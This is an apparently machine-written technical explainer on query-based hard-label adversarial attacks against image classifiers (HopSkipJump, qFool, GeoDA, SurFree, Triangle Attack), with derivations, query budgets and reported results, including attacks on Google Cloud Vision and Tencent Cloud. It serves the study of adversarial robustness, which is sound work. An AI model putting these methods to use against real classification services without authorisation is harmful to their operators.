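The L-infinity search also needs a finer tolerance, because an error of g in every pixel value adds up to a Euclidean error of g√d, which could be much larger than the short probes. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the tolerance by a further √d.

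### Where the queries go

Nearly all of HopSkipJump's queries are probes, and their number grows from 100 in iteration 1 to about 650 in iteration 42. On a 224 by 224 colour image, each binary search adds 26 queries for L2 or 35 for L-infinity. Each iteration also needs at least one query to test the step, plus another each time the attack halves the step.

Rahmati and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with their own GeoDA on ImageNet and report that HopSkipJump ran 6, 17 and 42 iterations for budgets of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries. The table shows the total number of queries that many L2 iterations should take, assuming that the first step length always succeeds. It leaves out the search for a starting image and the final binary search.

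| Budget | Reported iterations | Probes | Binary search | Step tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 1,083 | 156 | 6 | 1,245 |
| 5,000 | 17 | 4,859 | 442 | 17 | 5,318 |
| 20,000 | 42 | 18,450 | 1,092 | 42 | 19,584 |

By this count, the query budgets allow 5, 16 and 42 complete iterations, or 6, 17 and 43 if the last, unfinished one is included. Both sets of counts are within one iteration of the reported figures. The reported iterations need slightly more queries than the two smaller budgets allow, but fit within the largest.

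The total number of probes after T iterations is roughly 67 T^1.5, so doubling the number of iterations takes about 2.8 times as many queries. Chen and colleagues stopped at 25,000 queries, enough for about 49 iterations, and HopSkipJump had not converged on ImageNet by then. Reaching iteration 100, as in the running example, would take about 70,000 queries.

Binary search accounts for less than 6% of the queries over 42 iterations. It can still take up most of the waiting time, because the attacker can send the probes all at once but must send the binary-search queries one at a time. Even with unlimited parallel access, 42 iterations would need about 1,200 rounds of communication, 1,092 of them for binary search.

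The "maxnumevals" setting in the published code limits the probes in each iteration, not the total number of queries, according to the code's documentation as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of scientific software. This can easily distort comparisons with other attacks. Researchers who want to cap the total have to add their own counter.

### Why targeted attacks start farther away

An untargeted attack adds only as much noise to x as it takes to change the label, while a targeted attack has to start from an image of the chosen class, which Chen and colleagues pick at random. (One passage of their paper swaps the two starting methods, but the description of the experiments has them the right way round.)

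The first binary search ends farther from x in a targeted attack than in an untargeted one because it has to stay within a single class. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) describes the regions of individual target classes as usually narrower and more isolated. In its targeted attacks on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, HopSkipJump's median distance on ResNet-50 was about 93 after 100 queries. At the usual settings, the first iteration takes more than 100 queries, so this is essentially the distance from x to the first boundary point.

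From so far away, HopSkipJump uses most of a small query budget to estimate directions, and it completes only about three iterations in 500 queries. Swaminathan and Akgün criticize normal-estimating attacks in general for sampling around one point early on, when they could be moving.

### How the search gets stuck

HopSkipJump can also settle in a poor local minimum, a boundary point b that is much farther from x than the closest one. If the boundary is smooth at b, its normal there points directly away from x. A step along the normal lands farther out on the same line, and the binary search then returns to b. A more accurate estimate of the normal does not help, because it makes the attack return to b more exactly. Only errors in the estimate move the attack off the line, and the steps shrink relative to the distance from x as t grows.

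Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021), in *RamBoAttack*, tested Chen and colleagues' suspicion that the starting image can trap the search, using CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network. They defined a hard case as a pair of an original and a starting image for which an attack fails to get within a chosen distance of the original in its query budget. With a distance of 0.9 and a budget of 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump's hard cases were unevenly spread across the pairs of classes. In one hard case, an attack meant to make the network label a car as a dog had stopped improving, even with 100,000 queries.

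Which starting image worked better depended on the attack. For the same image of a car, HopSkipJump did better starting from one photograph of a dog, while the Boundary Attack did better starting from another. Vo and colleagues know of no way to identify a good starting image in advance, and trying several uses up queries.

An attack may end at a large distance because it is stuck or because no closer adversarial image exists, and the distance alone does not show which. RamBoAttack, developed by Vo and colleagues, provides better evidence that attacks get stuck. It starts with an existing method such as HopSkipJump and, when progress stalls, moves small square blocks of pixels towards their original values while keeping the target label. With the same 50,000 queries, it had about a tenth as many hard cases at distance limits from 0.9 to 1.1, so a closer adversarial image did exist in most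 of the hard cases.

Vo and colleagues also blame noisy estimates, which they expect where the gradient becomes small. A small gradient alone does not make HopSkipJump's estimate noisy. Multiplying the score difference S by a small positive number shrinks the gradient but doesn't change the sign of S, so the classifier's answers stay the same. The estimate gets worse only if the gradient is small relative to the boundary's curvature or to the classifier's numerical precision.

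Vo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-dimensional classifier whose boundary is the curve of a sixth-degree polynomial. They ran each attack 100,000 times from the same starting point. HopSkipJump found the closest boundary point in 2.5% of the runs, and the Boundary Attack never did. From other starting points, every attack could find the closest point.

The example shows how a search can end in the wrong local minimum, but the 2.5% figure is not a guide to performance on images because HopSkipJump's settings assume a large d. With d = 2, the usual rules would make the probe radius half of D and stop the binary search once its interval had shrunk to about a third of its original length. If Vo and colleagues kept these rules, the estimates would have been poor for reasons that do not apply to images.

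Published results on ImageNet differ so much that local minima may not fully explain them. Swaminathan and Akgün found that targeted HopSkipJump had a median distance of about 80 on ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries. Chen and colleagues had reported 10.95 after the same number of queries on the same type of network. The image pairs in the newer experiment were not unusually difficult, since three later attacks reached medians between 4.2 and 6.6 on them. A difference in code or settings seems more likely than a much higher rate of bad starts, but Swaminathan and Akgün do not discuss the discrepancy.

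The Targeted Edge-informed Attack (TEA) offers a way to start closer to the original image. It blends the smooth areas of the target-class photograph towards the original and largely preserves the photograph's edges, which help to keep the target label. It then repeats this on small patches, without estimating a normal to the boundary. Across four networks, TEA needed an average of 251 queries to reduce the distance by 60%, while the next-fastest attack needed 845.

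Once TEA's progress stalls, the attacker can switch to a method that follows the boundary. Swaminathan and Akgün used CGBA-H. On ResNet-50, the combination reached a median distance of 41 after 1,000 queries, compared with 59 for CGBA-H alone. The better start made little difference by 20,000 queries, when the medians were 4.0 for the combination and 4.2 for CGBA-H alone.

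## qFool and GeoDA: searching from the image under a flat-boundary assumption

HopSkipJump steps away from the boundary point b and returns to the boundary nearby. After computing each estimate v at b, qFool and GeoDA instead go back to the original image x and search for the smallest r at which x + rv is adversarial.

This works if the boundary is nearly flat from b to the boundary point closest to x. The normal is then almost the same at both points, and the smallest change that moves x to the boundary runs along it. The attacker needs b only to estimate the normal. With a perfect estimate, searching from x along the normal would reach the closest point, at distance h, no matter how far away b was.

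### The evidence for flat boundaries

Both attacks rely mainly on evidence from *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016). Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard also co-wrote the qFool and GeoDA papers.

For each point on the boundary, the 2016 paper considers the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, on whichever side has less room. It defines the curvature of the whole boundary as 1 divided by the smallest radius among these balls. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size, so its curvature is zero.

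Fawzi and colleagues did not compute this number for real networks, because it is hard to approximate in high dimensions. Instead, they tested a prediction about attacks that change the image only within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. If the curvature is low enough, the smallest adversarial change in that subspace should be about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one overall, or ten times as long for m = d/100. They checked this on four trained networks, with 1,000 images each and subspaces as small as m = d/100. The average ratio was within 10% of the prediction in every case, and within 4% for the two ImageNet networks.

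They also plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers. Each slice contained the direction of the smallest adversarial change and one random direction. The boundaries looked almost straight except at junctions, where the regions of two different wrong classes meet. In one of the three plots, the curve was flat enough to meet the theorem's condition for m = d/1,000, which requires a radius of curvature of at least 5,000h.

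The preprint *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) measured boundary curvature directly on two small CIFAR-10 networks. For each of 1,000 images, the researchers found the closest boundary point and computed the principal curvatures there, which measure how sharply the boundary bends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Most of these curvatures were close to zero, but a few were not.

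### What the evidence does not cover

Agreement with the √(d/m) rule does not prove that a boundary is flat. The theorem shows that low curvature leads to the rule, but boundaries with higher curvature might follow it too. The slices are also weak evidence of flatness. The curvature along a random direction is, on average, the mean of all the principal curvatures, so a few sharply curved directions among thousands of flat ones would hardly show. Positive and negative curvatures also partly cancel in the mean.

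Flatness along random directions still matters most for an attack that starts from random noise, because the noise puts b at a mostly random displacement from the closest boundary point. The errors in an estimated normal are also mostly random.

The 2017 preprint also found that different images share many of these curved directions, and it collected 200 shared directions from 100 training images. On the two networks, the smallest adversarial changes had components within the subspace spanned by these directions equal to 64% and 60% of their length, compared with 25% for random noise. The networks were therefore most vulnerable in the directions where their boundaries tended to curve.

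The measurements also concern boundaries between pairs of classes. An untargeted attack can end in any wrong class, so b may border a different class from the closest boundary point. The two points then lie on different surfaces, and even if each surface is flat, the normal at b may be a poor guide to the normal at the closest point, which the attacker needs.

According to *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), the curvature of decision boundaries can grow exponentially with depth in networks with random weights, so the flatness that Fawzi and colleagues observed probably comes from training and may differ between models. In *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, Sun (2025) estimated boundary curvature from labels alone on a wide range of classifiers and found a statistical link between curvature and robustness.

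Less is known about the points an attack passes through on its way to the closest one. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tracks curvature during attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. Its method, DPAttack, passed through regions of higher average curvature than the attacks it was compared with. But the paper uses the largest eigenvalue of the loss function's second-derivative matrix as a stand-in for boundary curvature. The exact formula also divides by the length of the gradient and includes only directions along the boundary, so the two measures can differ.

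*CGBA* (Reza et al., 2023) describes boundaries as mostly flat for untargeted attacks but often more curved for targeted ones. Ali Rahmati, the lead author of the GeoDA paper, co-wrote it.

### qFool step by step

The untargeted version of qFool by Liu and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to x until the label changes, then use binary search along the noise direction to find a boundary point b.
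2. Send a batch of probes around b and estimate the normal from the answers.
3. Search outwards from x along the estimate until the label changes. This gives a candidate boundary point.
4. Send another batch around the same b, recompute the estimate from all the probes of this round, and search again from x. Repeat this until the improvement becomes too small.
5. Make the last candidate the new b and start the next round.

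The attack ends when the query budget runs out. Step 4 is greedy, in that the attacker keeps probing at b as long as this noticeably shortens the perturbation, without planning for later rounds. The advantage is that the attacker does not have to decide in advance how many probes each image needs.

The stopping condition printed in the algorithm does not match this description. It uses each candidate's distance from b instead of from x and, taken literally, would end every round after one batch. Using the distance from x would fit the text, which refers to how fast the perturbation shrinks.

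In tests on 250 ImageNet images with 10,000 queries each, qFool took at most four rounds, and only two for over 30% of the images. The last round used most of the queries. Liu and colleagues explain that the short early rounds move b closer to the best adversarial image, so the boundary between the two is flatter and the estimate is more useful.

### Targeted qFool and the test on Google Cloud Vision

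Targeted attacks start at long distances, and Liu and colleagues do not treat the boundary as flat over such distances, so targeted qFool works much more like HopSkipJump. The attacker takes a small step from b along the estimated normal, then searches from x in the direction of that point for the new b. The process has converged when the line from x to b is parallel to the normal.

Liu and colleagues compared this version with the Boundary Attack on 250 pairs of ImageNet images. qFool found much smaller perturbations in the first several thousand queries, but the Boundary Attack had caught up by about 100,000 queries.

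Liu and colleagues also attacked one photograph of a school bus from nine starting images, three each of French loaves, golden retrievers and sunflowers. After about 100,000 queries, the root-mean-square change ranged from 4.5 to 7.6 levels out of 255. Starting closer to the photograph did not lead to a smaller final change. They suggest that the network may still treat images with similar pixel values very differently. Nine runs on one photograph are too few to establish a general pattern.

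Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, returns several tags with confidence scores. Liu and colleagues ignored the scores and used only the top tag, in an untargeted attack. They show two results:

| Original top tag | New top tag | Queries | Root-mean-square change, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog like mammal | Hair | 1,500 | 2.2 |
| Flag | Sky | 500 | 0.4 |

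Both changes are very small, and the query counts are far lower than in the laboratory tests. But the paper gives no success rate, and changing the top tag may be easier than causing a real misclassification. A photograph of a dog can reasonably have the tag "hair" too, so the attack may only have reordered tags that the service already assigned.

### GeoDA's linearised problem

GeoDA, by Rahmati and colleagues, turns the same idea into a general method for untargeted attacks. Like qFool, it alternates between estimating the normal and searching outwards from x, but it fixes the number of probes for each round in advance. It also covers measures of perturbation size other than the L2 norm.

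For a number p of at least 1, the Lp norm of a change r is

‖r‖ₚ = (|r₁|ᵖ + … + |r_d|ᵖ)^(1/p).

For p = 2 this is the L2 norm, and for p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes. As p grows towards infinity, it approaches the L-infinity norm. If the boundary is flat, with normal n at distance h from x, the attacker has to solve

minimise ‖r‖ₚ subject to n · r = h.

Rahmati and colleagues write this problem's constraint in terms of the boundary point b, which is equivalent because h = n · (b − x).

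The solution follows from Hölder's inequality, which limits the dot product of two vectors:

n · r ≤ ‖n‖_q ‖r‖ₚ, where q = p/(p − 1).

Since the left side has to equal h, no solution can have a norm smaller than h/‖n‖_q. For p greater than 1, a change reaches this minimum when each rᵢ has the same sign as nᵢ and its size is proportional to |nᵢ|^(q−1). Scaling it so that n · r = h gives

rᵢ = h · sign(nᵢ) · |nᵢ|^(q−1) / (|n₁|^q + … + |n_d|^q).

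For p = 2, q is also 2, and the solution is r = hn, a step along the normal. For p = infinity, q is 1, so |nᵢ|^(q−1) is 1 for every non-zero entry. Every pixel value then moves by h/‖n‖₁, as in the earlier derivation. As p approaches 1, the change concentrates on the pixel value with the largest entry in n.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, the flat boundary has unit normal n = (0.8, 0.6), and the image is at L2 distance h = 0.1 from the boundary. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is (0.08, 0.06) in L2, about (0.071, 0.071) in L-infinity, and (0.125, 0) in L1. Each change reaches the boundary at a different point.

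Equation 13 of the GeoDA paper, the general formula for the search direction, omits the factor |nᵢ|^(q−1). It therefore gives the vector of signs for every p, which is correct only for p = infinity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had included the factor in the corresponding formula for DeepFool, with a footnote referring to Hölder's inequality. The error does not affect the L2 attack as Rahmati and colleagues describe it, because they treat p = 2 separately and search along the estimated normal itself. Using equation 13 for p = 2 would make perturbations about 25% longer than necessary if the normal's entries were roughly Gaussian.

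The printed algorithm is also inconsistent in that it measures the distance to the boundary along the solution of the linearised problem but then moves that distance along the estimated normal. These directions agree only for p = 2. The update rule in the paper's text uses the correct direction for both.

### Changing as few pixel values as possible

Rahmati and colleagues use the L1 norm to find sparse perturbations, which change only a small share of an image's pixel values. The L1 solution above cannot work directly on a large image. In the running example, the largest entry of a normal with roughly Gaussian entries would be about 0.012. Reaching the boundary by changing only the corresponding pixel value would require a change of more than 80, but pixel values run from 0 to 1.

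The sparse version of GeoDA therefore keeps pixel values within their limits and changes as many of them as needed. The attacker first runs the L2 attack to get a boundary point and an estimated normal, which together define an estimated flat boundary, and then sets the k pixel values with the largest entries in the estimated normal to 0 or 1, depending on each entry's sign. A binary search finds the smallest k for which the image crosses the estimated boundary.

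This last search requires no queries, because the attacker can compute which side of the estimated boundary an image is on. But crossing the estimated boundary does not guarantee that the label changes. Rahmati and colleagues therefore move the estimated boundary farther from x, which raises both the success rate and the number of changed values.

They tested the method on 350 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and compared it with SparseFool, a white-box attack:

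| Attack | Queries | Success rate | Median share of pixel values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse GeoDA | 500 | 88.44% | 4.29% |
| Sparse GeoDA | 2,000 | 90.25% | 3.04% |
| Sparse GeoDA | 10,000 | 91.17% | 2.36% |
| SparseFool | White-box | 100% | 0.23% |

With 10,000 queries, sparse GeoDA changed about 3,600 of the image's 150,528 values, ten times as many as SparseFool. The changes are also easy to see because the attack sets each affected value to its minimum or maximum.

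Part of the gap probably comes from errors in the estimated normal, which make the attacker choose the wrong pixel values to change. The order of selection may also increase the number of changed values, because starting with the largest entries of the normal minimises the total change but not necessarily that number. For example, raising a pixel value from 0.95 to 1 contributes little, even if its entry in the normal is large.

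### When returning to the image helps

Searching from x makes an attack much more dependent on an accurate estimate. The calculation below uses the flat-boundary model and appears in neither paper. If the estimate v has length 1 and alignment a, each unit of distance along v brings the attacker only a units closer to the boundary. The search from x therefore reaches the boundary at distance

h / a.

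In the running example, the alignment is 0.065, so the search meets the boundary at a distance of 1/0.065, or about 15.4, from x. This is farther than the old boundary point, which was at 10. With the same estimate, HopSkipJump's step would shorten the distance to about 9.4.

HopSkipJump does better here because it keeps the information in b. The line from x to b already has an alignment of h/D = 0.1 with the normal, and a step from b adds the estimate to that direction. Searching from x uses only the estimate. This gives the same result as a HopSkipJump step of unlimited length, because the longer the step, the less its starting point affects the direction from x to its endpoint.

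A restart from x helps only if h/a is smaller than D, which means

a > h/D.

The alignment formula for Gaussian probes then gives the number of probes needed in the running example:

| Distance after the restart | Alignment needed | Probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no improvement) | 0.10 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 9,900 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 79,000 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 1,100,000 |

The condition is easy to meet early in an attack. On a flat boundary, random noise must be about √d times as long as h to change the label, so a typical attack on a 224 by 224 image starts at about 388h. Any alignment above 0.0026 then improves on the starting point. GeoDA's first round uses 70 probes, which give an alignment of about 0.017 and reduce the distance to about 58h.

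The next round needs an alignment above 0.017. Each restart leaves the attacker at h/a, so each round must reach a higher alignment than the previous one, which takes more probes on a flat boundary. This explains why the last round used most of the queries in qFool's tests, and it supports GeoDA's schedule, which gives each round more probes than the one before.

If the boundary were exactly flat, however, the attacker would do best to use every probe in a single round, because the normal would be the same everywhere and moving to a closer b would not help. When Rahmati and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the queries, the single round performed worst. This suggests that real boundaries bend noticeably between the noisy starting point and the closest adversarial image, and that later rounds correct for the bend. To avoid wasting the earlier probes, Rahmati and colleagues suggest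 averaging the new estimate with previous ones, giving the recent ones more weight.

GeoDA's printed algorithm does not check whether a new boundary point is closer to x than the old one. If an estimate is too poor, the attack moves to a point farther from x, and if this happens in the last round, it returns that point. qFool's printed algorithm also accepts the last candidate of each round without a final comparison. Comparing the two points needs no queries, because the attacker has both images and can compute their distances from x. The attacker can then keep the closer point and send more probes from there.

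Curvature can make a restart fail completely. Reza and colleagues point out that a search along the estimated normal may miss a narrow adversarial region. Suppose the adversarial region is a ball of radius R at distance h from x. A line from x with alignment a touches the ball only if

√(1 − a²) ≤ R / (R + h),

which for small a requires R to be at least about 2h/a². With an alignment of 0.065, the radius must be more than 470 times h, or the line passes the ball without ever reaching it. HopSkipJump's step of length 1 in the running example needs a radius of only 7.7.

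A ball is a severe test because it curves away from x in every direction. The flattest slice that Fawzi and colleagues describe, with a radius of at least 5,000h, would cause little difficulty. But a targeted attack often faces a smaller, more curved region, which a line from x is much more likely to miss.

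## SurFree and Triangle Attack: searching planes without estimating the normal

While HopSkipJump, qFool and GeoDA send probes to estimate the normal, the attacker's best adversarial image stays the same. Maho and colleagues designed SurFree to avoid this. When they plotted the distance from x against the number of queries, the curves for these attacks had long plateaus, each followed by a drop. The plateaus were visible even when the curves were averaged over 350 ImageNet images, because these attacks send their batches of probes at the same query counts for every image. According to Maho and colleagues, the plateaus did not appear in earlier papers because those papers plotted distance against iterations.

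Maho and colleagues also noticed that HopSkipJump's batch size hardly affected how fast the attack converged. Smaller batches gave poorer estimates and smaller improvements, but more frequent ones. They therefore cut the batch to zero and used the queries to try more directions.

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) divides hard-label attacks into two steps: choosing a path through the space of images, and searching along it for an adversarial image closer to x. SurFree chooses the path at random, so its progress depends on how much closer to x the attacker can get along a random path.

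### The circle of best candidates

The attacker holds a boundary point b at distance D from x and draws a random direction v perpendicular to the line from x to b. SurFree looks for the next image only in the plane spanned by that line and v. Under the flat-boundary model, the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line through b, and the point on the boundary line closest to x is the foot of the perpendicular from x.

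The attacker does not know how the boundary line is tilted, but for any tilt, x, b and the foot of the perpendicular from x to the line form a triangle with a right angle at the foot. By Thales's theorem, the foot lies on the circle whose diameter runs from x to b. Turning the line around b only moves the foot along this circle, so the attacker can ignore the rest of the plane. Sun explains the path in the same way.

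Write u for the unit vector from x towards b, and θ for the angle between u and the direction from x to a candidate. The point on the circle at angle θ is

z(θ) = x + D cos θ (u cos θ + v sin θ),

and its distance from x is D cos θ. An angle of 0 gives b, and the point moves towards x as the angle approaches 90 degrees. Negative angles give the other half of the circle.

Maho and colleagues derive the circle by fixing a distance from x and finding the angle that makes a candidate adversarial for the widest range of tilts. The cosine of that angle is the distance divided by D, which gives the same points.

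Let ψ be the angle at which the foot lies, and suppose it is positive. The normal of the boundary line within the plane is then u cos ψ + v sin ψ, and the line is at distance D cos ψ from x. A candidate is adversarial if it reaches at least that far along the normal:

D cos θ cos(θ − ψ) ≥ D cos ψ.

Because 2 cos θ cos(θ − ψ) equals cos(2θ − ψ) + cos ψ, the condition simplifies to cos(2θ − ψ) ≥ cos ψ, which holds exactly when θ lies between 0 and ψ. Along the correct half of the circle, the label therefore changes only once, from adversarial to non-adversarial at the best angle, so a binary search can find that angle.

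Suppose D = 10 and the best angle is 30 degrees. The candidate at 20 degrees is 9.40 from x and adversarial, while the one at 40 degrees is 7.66 from x and not adversarial. A binary search between them converges to 30 degrees, where the distance is 10 cos 30° = 8.66. The candidate at −20 degrees is also 9.40 from x, but it is on the wrong half of the circle and keeps the original label, so the attacker has to find the correct half first.

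### One iteration of SurFree

With the default settings, an iteration runs as follows:

1. Draw a random direction, on ImageNet from the low image frequencies. Remove its components along u and along up to 100 previous directions, and scale the rest to length 1. This is v.
2. Query the candidates at 30, −30, 20, −20, 10 and −10 degrees, in that order, and stop at the first adversarial one. Maho and colleagues call this the sign search.
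3. If all six fail, give up v, lower the largest angle by 2% and return to step 1. The other angles shrink in proportion.
4. If one succeeds, run a binary search between that angle and the next larger one in the series. It takes at most ten queries and stops early if the remaining range is below 1% of D. The result is the new b, and the largest angle rises by about 2%.

If the first candidate succeeds, the binary search covers the range from 30 to 40 degrees. As printed, the algorithm also discards a direction that succeeds only at the last angle tested, because it uses "less than" where it should use "less than or equal to".

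In Maho and colleagues' tests, the rate at which the largest angle adapts made no significant difference as long as it was above zero. Testing more than three angles on each side did not help either, because the binary search refines the angle anyway.

The largest angle rises after a success and falls after a failure by the same factor, so it settles where about half of the directions succeed. The attacker then discards the half of the directions whose best angles are smallest. If the normal's components along random directions are roughly Gaussian, this gives up only about 7% of the possible improvement.

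Remembering 100 directions keeps the attacker from searching the same ones again. This makes little difference at first on large images, because random directions in 150,528 dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway, but it matters more on small images or in a small subspace.

SurFree can start from an image of a chosen class, but Maho and colleagues define and test it as an untargeted attack. Reza and colleagues treat it as untargeted only.

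### Correcting for curvature, and a test of the parts

When the boundary is curved, the binary search still ends at a boundary point on the circle, but a closer boundary point may lie elsewhere in the plane. SurFree has an optional correction for this, which Maho and colleagues adapted from John Earl's watermark attack.

After finding a boundary point at angle θ*, the attacker takes the direction at half that angle and uses a second binary search to find the distance δ at which it crosses the boundary. The attacker now knows the distance to the boundary at three angles: D at 0, δ at θ*/2 and D cos θ* at θ*. Let M be the average of D and D cos θ*. The parabola through the three distances is lowest at the angle

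θ*/2 + θ* D(1 − cos θ*) / (8(M − δ)).

A third binary search finds the boundary in this direction, and the attacker keeps the closest point found.

The correction does not help on a flat boundary. In the example with D = 10 and a best angle of 30 degrees, δ is 8.97 and the parabola's minimum is at 28.8 degrees. At that angle the boundary is 8.662 from x, slightly farther than the point the attacker already had, at 8.660, so the two extra searches use queries without reducing the distance.

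Maho and colleagues tested how much each part of SurFree contributes by attacking 100 MNIST images of handwritten digits. The target was a small convolutional network with 99.14% accuracy. The attack used up to 1,000 queries per image and drew directions from the whole pixel space. They tested one version that stopped after the sign search and another that added the binary search, each with and without the parabola.

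| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Sign search only | Competitive only at the beginning |
| Sign search and binary search | Best compromise between average distance and consistency |
| Parabola added | Large gains in some directions, but slower progress and more variable results |

Maho and colleagues measured the consistency by attacking a single image 20 times. The regular version, without the parabola, assumes a flat boundary, and they conclude that this is accurate enough for rapid progress. The test supports their conclusion for one small network, but it is weaker evidence for ImageNet classifiers or for the end of a long attack, when a small error in the angle matters more.

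### Why the distance drops quickly and then slowly

The flat-boundary model also predicts how SurFree's progress slows. The following calculation does not appear in Maho and colleagues' paper. It assumes that the attacker starts from a random direction, that each later direction is random and perpendicular to the earlier ones, and that each search finds the best angle exactly.

At the start, the cosine of the angle between the normal n and the line from x to b is h/D. Searching the plane of a new direction v finds the boundary point closest to x in that plane, and this adds (n · v)² to the squared cosine. Since n has length 1 and d components, each random direction adds 1/d on average. The starting direction also contributes about 1/d, so after k further directions the squared cosine is about (k + 1)/d, and

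D ≈ h √(d / (k + 1)).

The distance therefore falls roughly as 1/√k. This agrees with Fawzi and colleagues' theorem on random subspaces, because the attacker has in effect found the closest boundary point in a random subspace of k + 1 dimensions. The table gives the formula's values for a 224 by 224 colour image with h = 1.

| Directions searched | Distance | Typical best angle in the next plane | Further reduction it allows |
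|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 388 | 45° | 29% |
| 10 | 117 | 17° | 4% |
| 100 | 39 | 5.7° | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1.8° | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.6° | 0.005% |

A best angle of 30 degrees is thus typical only around the third plane. When D reaches 10, as in the running example, the attacker has searched about 1,500 directions, and the next one typically shortens the distance by 0.03%. Each halving of the distance requires four times as many directions in total. Drawing directions from a well-chosen subspace speeds up the search by lowering the effective d.

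But the model does not explain why SurFree should do better than attacks that estimate the normal. By the alignment formula for Gaussian probes, N probes give a squared alignment of about 0.64N/d when N is much smaller than d. One probe therefore contributes nearly two thirds as much as one SurFree direction, but a direction takes six queries if it fails and up to sixteen if it succeeds. At ten queries per direction, 1,000 queries would bring SurFree from 10 to about 9.7 in the running example. After 1,000 probes, a HopSkipJump step of the best length would reach 8.4.

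The same sum explains the observation that led Maho and colleagues to SurFree. Squared alignments add across batches, so ten batches of 100 probes contribute about as much as one batch of 1,000, but they require extra binary searches. This does not imply that sending no probes would be even better.

Even so, SurFree performed best at small query budgets in Maho and colleagues' comparisons, including on MNIST, where it searched the whole pixel space. The most likely reason is that the boundary is curved, and SurFree moves b after every successful direction, so it never relies for long on measurements from a distant part of the boundary. HopSkipJump also rarely takes a step of the best length.

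Reza and colleagues dispute that skipping the estimate saves queries. Their attack, CGBA, searches the same circle but in a plane that contains an estimated normal, and it does better. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses CGBA's version of the circle to search a neural network's compressed representation of images.

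### Triangle Attack

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, replace the circle with an adjustable arc. They start from the fact that x, the current adversarial image and the next one form a triangle. Let D be the distance from x to the current image, β the angle at x, and α the angle at the next image. By the law of sines,

new distance = D sin(α + β) / sin α.

The distance falls when β + 2α is more than 180 degrees. If α is 90 degrees, the new distance is D cos β, and the candidates lie on SurFree's circle. Any other fixed α gives a different circular arc between x and the current image. With D = 10 and β = 30 degrees, the candidate is 8.66 from x if α is 90 degrees, 8.16 if α is 95.7 degrees, and 9.16 if α is 84.3 degrees.

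These are also the limits of the range, since Wang and colleagues keep α within 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) of a right angle. Their arcs therefore stay close to SurFree's circle. A wider range lowered the success rate in their tests.

For each plane, the attacker draws a random direction from the lowest 10% of image frequencies and first tests a small β, usually 11.25 degrees, on both sides. If both candidates fail, the attacker abandons the plane. If one succeeds, the attacker runs a two-round binary search for a larger β that still works.

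The attacker raises α by 0.01 radians after an adversarial answer, to look for smaller perturbations, and lowers it by only 0.0005 radians after a failure, because failures are much more common. Twenty failures cancel one success, so α stays level when about one query in 21 succeeds.

Triangle Attack uses two queries on a plane where the search fails, compared with six in SurFree. It also saves queries by not returning to the boundary after each improvement. When Wang and colleagues added a binary search to return to the boundary, the success rate fell, most clearly at the strictest limit on perturbation size.

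How much the adjustable angle contributes is less clear. Suppose that the boundary is flat and the current image lies on it, and let ψ again be the best angle on SurFree's circle. A candidate is then adversarial exactly when

β ≤ ψ + 90° − α.

Lowering α makes the first test easier to pass. But the closest adversarial point on the arc is at distance D cos ψ / sin α, which is smallest when α is a right angle. Within the limits on α, the distance is at most 0.5% above that minimum. On a flat boundary, then, adjusting α can help only by keeping the attacker from abandoning a plane too early.

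### Results within 1,000 queries

Wang and colleagues attacked 200 ImageNet images on each of five networks, with at most 1,000 queries per image. They measured the root-mean-square change per pixel value, so their limits of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 correspond to about 26, 13 and 2.6 levels out of 255. The table shows the share of images for which Triangle Attack stayed within each limit.

| Network | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.01 |
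|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 95% | 44.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 96.5% | 81.5% | 30% |
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 94% | 51.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 99% | 88.5% | 40% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.5% | 92.5% | 43.5% |

The first column is the least informative, because changes of 26 levels are easy to see. In a larger test with 1,000 images on VGG-16, Triangle Attack led SurFree by about three percentage points at the strictest limit.

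Much of Triangle Attack's success comes from its choice of directions. When Wang and colleagues ran the attack on ResNet-18 in pixel space instead of among low frequencies, the success rate at the strictest limit fell from 51.5% to 3%. The usual frequency transform preserves lengths and angles, so the triangles work equally well in either space, and only the planes the attacker tries are different.

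Triangle Attack is weaker at large query budgets. At the strictest limit on ResNet-18, its success rate stayed at or below 60% even with 10,000 queries. The fixed starting value of β is a likely cause. Under the flat-boundary model, a plane whose best angle is below 5.7 degrees fails the first test even at the lowest α. The typical best angle falls below that after about 100 random directions. An image slightly inside the adversarial region can pass with a somewhat smaller best angle, but SurFree's shrinking angles suit this stage better.

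Wang and colleagues suggest using Triangle Attack only early in an attack. After 2,000 queries, they switched to the normal estimate from QEBA, a variant of HopSkipJump that draws its probes from a subspace. The combination reached 95% success at the strictest limit with 7,000 queries, while the best other attack reached 92% with 9,000.

They also attacked Tencent Cloud's image-recognition service, using 20 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. Several of the researchers worked at Tencent.

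| Limit | Successes after 200 queries | After 500 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
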